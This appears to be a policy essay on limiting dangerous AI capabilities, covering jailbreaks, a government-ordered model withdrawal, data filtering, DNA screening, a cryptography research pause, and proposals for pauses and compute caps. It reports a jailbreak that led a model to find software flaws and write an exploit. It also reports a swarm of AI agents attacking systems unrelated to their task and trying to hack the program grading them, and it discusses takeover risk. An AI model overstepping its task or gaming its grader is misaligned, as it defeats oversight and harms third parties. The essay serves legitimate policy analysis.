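Scope alone is a poor predictor of whether a restriction will succeed. When few people wanted the restricted technology, broad bans such as those on reproductive cloning held with little verification, and so did the narrow pause on recombinant DNA research. When demand was strong, Soviet buyers evaded narrow export controls on machine tools, Syria violated the sweeping ban on chemical weapons, and Russia's neighbours withdrew from the sweeping ban on landmines.

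The partial test ban is the most useful exception. The superpowers badly wanted to test, but they largely kept to the treaty because others could detect an open-air explosion and because they could get most of the same data from underground tests, which the negotiators had left legal. The limits on encryption key length and chip speed were just as narrow, but exporters and buyers had more to gain from getting round them and could often do so legally. A narrow rule therefore seems to last longer when others can detect violations and the parties have an acceptable alternative, though that alternative may be nearly as dangerous as what the rule forbids.

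Scope is a better guide to cost. The satellite controls and the 2025 suspension of pathogen research both restricted much work that officials had little reason to fear. Verification could have reduced that loss only if officials could tell harmless work from dangerous work, and in that case they could probably have written narrower rules from the start.

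## Limits on specific AI capabilities

To write narrow rules for AI, officials have to separate a dangerous capability from related harmless ones. If they want to restrict help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or code-breaking, they have to define the capability, measure whether a model has it, decide what the developer must do if it does, and detect violations.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to assess whether a model might give "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The act defines this capability but lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, which they must publish and follow. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about equally capable models without either breaking the law.

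The federal government's rules are harder to judge because it hasn't published them. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that called for a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework for these "covered frontier models" in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which test results lead to a review or whether officials treat companies alike.

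### Where a rule against hacking can fail

A rule against "finding vulnerabilities" would stop a great deal of defensive work, because security staff search their own software for the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats a search for flaws as ambiguous and a request to chain together several exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws) as clearly harmful. Regulators could instead ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. That is closer to the real danger, but the answer changes whenever somebody releases a better model, so a model that falls under the rule might be unremarkable six months later.

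To measure hacking ability, testers usually give a model practice systems to break into and count its successes. The score depends on how much time, computing power and software they allow it, so a low score may only reflect those limits. High scores can mislead too, as research on biology has shown. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent of their questions about practical laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a randomised trial of 153 novices, held in summer 2025, in which access to AI models did not clearly help with laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against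 6.6 percent of those with just the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and today's models are much stronger. Still, a regulator who had seen only the question scores would probably have expected a large difference.

Once a model passes the threshold, the developer might have to report the result, add safeguards, limit access to the model or withhold it. Anthropic chose a graded approach in June 2026, somewhat like the containment levels for recombinant DNA. It released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Such a duty fails if the developer cannot practically carry it out, or if most of the burden falls on people who were never dangerous.

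That second problem is hard to avoid when companies try to detect misuse. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A looser setting would block fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it considered probably benign.

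Users can also "jailbreak" a model by wording a request to get past its safeguards. Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent this completely. It distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a class of behaviours. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much more an attacker could do with it than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. No agreed scale of this kind existed when the American government first ordered a company to withdraw a model over a jailbreak.

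### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, abroad or in the United States, including its employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

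American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order could affect customers within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

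The order came ten days after the president had set up a review process that, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes, was voluntary. According to an article in Just Security, he could not lawfully have made that process compulsory without a statute. The Commerce Department used its export powers instead. Anthropic complied, and the restrictions ended within three weeks, so the episode gives little guidance on how far a court would let the department use those powers.

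Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Many less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight that it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covers only those flaws. The same jailbreak might have been more useful on harder targets, where Fable 5 had a bigger advantage over its rivals. The government hasn't published the evidence that would settle the matter.

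The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The partners were about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reports.

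By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The order therefore changed how Anthropic works with the government, though it did little about the flaw that prompted it.

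OpenAI ran into similar pressure that month. According to RANE (2026), it agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, but said this shouldn't become "the long-term default". A commentator in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory approval in practice. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks that PYMNTS repeated.

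Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on statute and technical facts. The lack of such a process seems the fairest criticism of the June order. Officials had imposed a duty without publishing a definition of the dangerous capability or a test for it, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could know what would trigger the next order.

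### Points of control

Besides holding back a model, developers and governments can limit what people can do with it by acting during its training or when somebody tries to obtain physical materials.

| Point of control | What the controller does | Effect on open-weight models | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes dangerous material before training | Some, even after release | Supplying or retraining on the missing material |
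| Access | Lets only vetted customers use a model or its riskier version | None once the weights are public | Stolen accounts, rival models |
| Release | Holds a model back after a test | Only before the weights are public | Theft, rival models |
| Physical supplies | Checks orders for items such as synthetic DNA | Applies whichever model the buyer used | Unscreened sellers, disguised sequences |

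Limits on access and release depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Vetting also leaves out many defenders. A hundred organisations regained access to Mythos 5 early, but a small hospital with old software has as much reason as a power company to look for flaws.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dual-use biology from their training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this more than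 ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Such resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

Other experiments differ in how much filtering achieved. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reduced a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a much larger effect by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest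 filtered model did about as well on medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size. This is encouraging, though their models were far smaller than commercial ones.

Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. Moonshot made the weights public on November 4, so people can now try to train the missing material back in.

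The more likely explanation is that hacking draws heavily on programming and logical reasoning, which no developer wants to remove, although Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot. Knowledge of particular pathogens is easier to filter out, since a model that has never read about them can't work out every laboratory detail from general principles. Filtering may therefore protect reasonably well against biological weapons but only weakly against hacking.

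Filtering training data looks even less effective against code-breaking. Pimpale (2026) argues in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break public-key encryption simply by being good at mathematics. A developer could remove every paper on code-breaking and still produce a model that finds a shortcut nobody has written about.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who uses AI to plan a biological weapon still has to make it. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with other executives and scientists, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make such checks compulsory. Screening at this point is also consistent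 with the pathogen funding rules, which do not restrict most purely computational research.

On November 5 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that will take full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening software, partly by trying to fool it.

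The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The machine must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Breaking the rules carries much the same penalties as breaking the pathogen funding ban, including up to five years without federal money.

A coronavirus has about 30,000 nucleotides, so the 50-nucleotide limit makes it very hard to order one in pieces too short to screen. Disguised sequences are a greater worry. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. Updated versions of the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. A list of known sequences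 can miss new ones, just as the chemical weapons schedules left out Novichoks, but software that recognises related designs can catch more of them.

The policy's larger weakness is that it binds only buyers with federal funding. Suppliers may screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a rule for the whole market, presumably because firms that screen now compete with others that save money by skipping the checks. A later administration could also weaken the policy without a vote in Congress, and NIST's work depends on funding.

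### The pause in cryptography research

Code-breaking has no comparable bottleneck, since an attacker needs only a method and enough computing power. The American government has therefore tried to slow the search for methods. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of December 6, VandeHei (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that year that they were making unexpectedly quick progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, which some intelligence officials feared China might steal.

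The public heard about the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods rely on different mathematics, originally chosen to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's notice, which warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials also said there was no immediate threat.

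In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, and were moving their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They announced no pause and defended testing models' cryptographic capabilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

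The press reports that followed differ on which companies had paused. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. A Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement.

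These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A company could stop looking for new attacks while still testing each model before release, and the joint statement does not say that research continued as before. On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind much post-quantum cryptography, so either it had finished that work before October or its pause did not cover everything. All three companies most likely cut back, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

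Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies might have to limit what commercial users can do, and the NSA might see important findings first. This would go well beyond the voluntary review of papers in the 1980s. It was not clear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

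Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, objects to slowing the research. She accepts that people who find a flaw should disclose it carefully, so that others have time to fix it. But she argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, and that people should trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, thinks that foreign companies will do the work that Americans can't.

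The pause has already delayed some research. One of the Reuters sources said that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

Goldwasser's argument is strongest for post-quantum methods. Governments are telling everyone to adopt them quickly, so a hidden flaw in them would be worse than one in the codes they replace. The results Anthropic published in November pose no practical threat to today's systems, but research of this kind could reveal such a flaw before banks and governments finish switching. A pause that covered only attacks on the older codes would avoid much of the harm of stopping such research. It is not public whether the NSA asked for that or for something wider.

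### What a delay is worth

The main objection to all such limits, which considerable evidence supports, is that dangerous skills grow out of general ability and soon spread. Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking than its predecessor even though its developer had removed material about hacking. The weaknesses in encryption came to light while companies were testing unreleased models. An older Chinese model could reproduce the exploit that led to the June order. If open-weight models are only months behind, a limit on a leading American model delays the spread of a dangerous skill by only months.

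People who favour limits can reply that a few months are useful if defenders use them. Suppose defenders need *D* months to fix a weakness that attackers could exploit today. A restriction delays attackers by *L* months but also slows defenders by *s* months. The period of danger changes from *D* to *D* + *s* − *L*, so the restriction helps only if *L* is greater than *s*. If the fix takes nine months and the restriction delays attackers by three, the danger lasts six months instead of nine. If the restriction also slows defenders by four months, the danger lasts ten months, one longer than with no restriction.

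By this measure, the June order probably did more harm than good. Attackers could turn to other models, while defenders lost Fable 5 and the few vetted partners also lost Mythos 5. The case for the cryptography pause is stronger, because companies can install post-quantum methods without discovering new attacks on the old ones. But some companies won't finish until mid-2027, and if the 90-day estimate is right, Chinese laboratories could have similar models well before then. The pause would still shorten the period of danger, unless it also slowed American work on post-quantum methods.

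Unlike a software flaw, a biological threat may have no quick fix. Software companies can send out an update overnight, but vaccines take months at best and do not exist for many pathogens. Delaying one model's release by a few months would therefore achieve little if another model could soon give the same help. DNA screening doesn't depend on such a delay, because the supplier checks the order regardless of which model helped design it. For now, though, privately funded buyers in the United States can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

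## Pauses and general limits on AI development

People who favour general limits on AI development see cases like Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence that narrow limits are not enough. They argue that if a dangerous skill comes from general ability, only a limit on general ability will reliably cover it.

They also fear that developers will lose control of a very capable system, a danger that bans on particular skills don't address well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks that within a year a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

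Supporters also argue that general limits would be easier to monitor than limits on particular skills. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, whereas an outsider cannot see a skill inside a model.

### A halt, a slower pace, a cap or a licence

Proposals for general limits differ a lot in what they would stop.

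| Limit | What it restricts | What developers could still do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | All training that makes the leading models more capable | Sell existing models | Companies can prepare for the day it ends |
| Slower pace | How fast models improve | Train better models, but later | No agreed measure of speed |
| Cap on training computation | The size of a training run | Train any model below the cap | Better algorithms get more from the same computation |
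| Approval before release | Public release | Train stronger models | Companies may use unreleased models themselves |

Requiring a licence to release a model does little to prevent loss of control if the company is already using the model internally to write software. A halt to development addresses that danger most directly, but it also delays any benefits the next models would have brought to medicine and science.

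### The calls of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded an AI company that year. No leading company agreed to the pause, and no government ordered one.

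Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act independently to any significant degree, so he compares studying their safety to learning about human psychology from bacteria. However, the letter proposed using the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would check. Those rules might have been useful later, though Amodei is probably right that researchers could not yet have studied the behaviour that worries them most today.

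*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and the others would stop similar work, until they had adequate precautions. This avoids setting an arbitrary length for the pause, such as six months, but it depends on the tests detecting dangerous capabilities, and competitors who agree to stop work together may break competition law.

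The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. Existing AI products would not have been affected, but the statement included no test for superintelligence and did not specify who would decide when scientists agreed. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that American lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would go further and ban superintelligence permanently, with a new government department to enforce the ban.

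### Proposals for a slower pace

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading AI companies wanted to slow down. Over 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. A week later, in August, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed four ways to control that pace within the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group calls its proposals tentative.

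The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. They could still collect data for later use and make their existing models cheaper to run.

The next option would let some training resume. At least 70 percent of a company's computing power would go to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used its safety share to improve its products would be funding discoveries its competitors could read.

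Alternatively, companies could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one.

The project's preferred option is a limit on risk, once the government is ready for it. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would cap that chance, perhaps at 1 percent a month. In the project's example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes over. The limit is supposed to reduce that chance to about 40 percent.

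Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If the limit made the process a year longer, the combined risk would be about 60 percent, and each company's monthly maximum would have to be nearer 0.6 percent to keep it at 40. The larger problem is that nobody has a proven way to tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.6 percent risk. The project warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of computing power would be harder to abuse.

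Amodei published his essay in September. At the start of the year he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would simply carry on. He changed his mind about slowing down after AI began to speed up its own development that summer, and after the incident with OpenAI's agents. His plan has three steps:

1. each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's;
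2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it;
3. democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

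Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to the September essay, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees that competition makes the danger worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that keep every company in its current position. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives grew in October, when *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law.

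The White House has so far preferred promises from AI companies to limits on AI development. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may improve safety, but it does not limit the pace of AI development.

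### The bills before Congress

Three bills would go further than the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Conditions for release | Limits on pace |
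|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards | The regulator could set them |

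Only the SAFE AI Act could slow development itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop a model, such as computing power. The Center could also require a set level of human oversight, and so could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so the bill covers a danger from internal use that a licence for public release would miss.

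The draft gives the regulator these powers but doesn't set the limits, so it might produce a strict cap or nothing at all. Most of its measures would also take 18 months to start, as long as the whole dangerous period in the AI Futures Project's example. The exception is an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

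None of the three is close to becoming law. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of them. Eleven other or earlier AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

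A state may act first. On December 7, California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). Many leading AI companies are headquartered in California, so a state law could matter far beyond the state unless those companies moved the work elsewhere.

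### Computation thresholds in Europe and California

Existing laws use training computation to decide which developers have extra duties, not to stop development. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may add a model trained with less computation if it does.

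California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times Europe's, and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that trains a huge model therefore has fewer obligations in California than in Europe. The European Commission can change its threshold by regulation, while California's legislature would have to amend the law.

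In these laws, as in the chemical weapons treaty, a threshold determines who must report. If the threshold is somewhat wrong, some developers file unnecessary reports and others don't file reports they should. A cap would make training above the threshold illegal, so an error would either stop harmless work or permit dangerous work. The draft treaty on superintelligence that cites the Atomic Energy Act would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold.

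### How inspectors would check a cap

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking the computing that a country declares and making sure that it isn't hiding any. Put together, their methods suggest a procedure like this:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors count the chips and compare the totals with sales records.
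2. Security features in the chips, or devices attached to their network cables, record what they compute.
3. Inspectors repeat a sample of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the records are true.
4. They compare the declared work with what the site could have done, using measurements such as its electricity consumption. A large gap may mean hidden training.
5. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, while interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers give employees a chance to report violations.

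The fourth step has to be precise. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A site with 100,000 of them can do about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If inspectors could account for only 95 percent of the site's computation, the remaining 5 percent would be enough for a secret run of 10²⁵ operations every two months.

A strict cap is harder to verify than a loose one because breaking it takes fewer chips, which are easier to hide. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ operations over six months needs about 16,000 H100s, which with their cooling would use over 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. A run of 10²⁵ needs 1,600 chips, and one of 10²⁴ needs only 160, which would fit in an ordinary office building. However, a violation of a strict cap would also be a smaller step forward for the cheater.

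Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such checks. But they warn that until researchers solve several technical problems, cheats can probably get round the methods that rely on chips and attached devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though they depend on someone being willing to talk. The AI Futures Project calls computing that escapes an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to stop it building up before they negotiate.

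Even with perfect inspection, better algorithms would weaken the cap. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a fixed cap was set, a developer could comply with it and still build a model that would originally have needed eight times the permitted computation. The cap would become too loose over time, whereas export thresholds become too strict. Regulators could lower the cap every year, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. They could also restrict research on algorithms, as the draft treaty proposes, but that would mean policing what scientists study and tell one another, which American officials found difficult with cryptography.

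Developers can also improve a model after training it by letting it reason for longer, connecting it to other software or running thousands of copies together, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one. California's threshold covers later fine-tuning but not the computation used to run the model. A rule on how companies divide all their computing power, like the AI Futures Project's second option, would cover more of these methods, but auditors would have to know what every part of a data centre was doing.

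### "Agreements Have a Clock"

Even an agreement with good inspectors might become harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries, one of which is six months ahead, that pause AI development together. Both continue safety research, and either could secretly resume development.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Suppose its own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and copying closes a share *δ* of the gap *G*. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

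*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

In Gan's scenario, copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. With these values, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 16 months. Research speeds up as computers and models improve, which reduces the time to 12 months, still twice the original lead. Catching up takes this long because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes.

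The "clock" comes from the growth of computing power, which Gan assumes will double every six months even during the pause. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. A follower that cheats from the beginning needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two.

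Gan then asks whether monitoring can make cheating unprofitable at a price both countries will pay. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A successful cheat gets 3.2, while the country it deceives gets 0.6. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and have *w* months to do it, honesty pays when

*m* × *w* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

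Pausing is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept monitoring that costs it more than that. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, which limits *m* to about 0.056. The inequality then requires *w* to be at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on at least one country would do better to cheat or to refuse the agreement.

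| Change to the example | When the agreement remains workable |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | Until month 25.5 |
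| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Racing is as dangerous as in the AI Futures Project's example | Only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

When a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating on a pause would rather keep pausing than join the race, so its threat to resume development is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after several months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

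Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says some of the values behind them are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts. The model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in its scenario a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still reach the final stage first. It includes the cost of monitoring but not the harm of letting a rival's inspectors learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that harm would make agreement harder. But the general point about growing computing power does not depend on the exact numbers. It implies that an agreement would last longer if it also limited the production of new chips.

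The estimated benefits are just as sensitive to assumptions. In the model, a joint two-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can make the other's programme safe. If it can't, and the second country carries on, the chance is still 79 percent.

Gan's results also challenge the AI Futures Project's ranking of rules that bind only American companies. In those results, if the follower keeps racing, a limit on monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule confining researchers to older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most in the later stages, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Fixing the shares of computing power at 5 percent for development and 25 percent for safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the chance to 41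 percent. The project prefers the risk limit because it would slow the later stages. That reasoning may be sound for an international agreement, but the limit may backfire for a country acting alone.

### What nuclear inspection can teach

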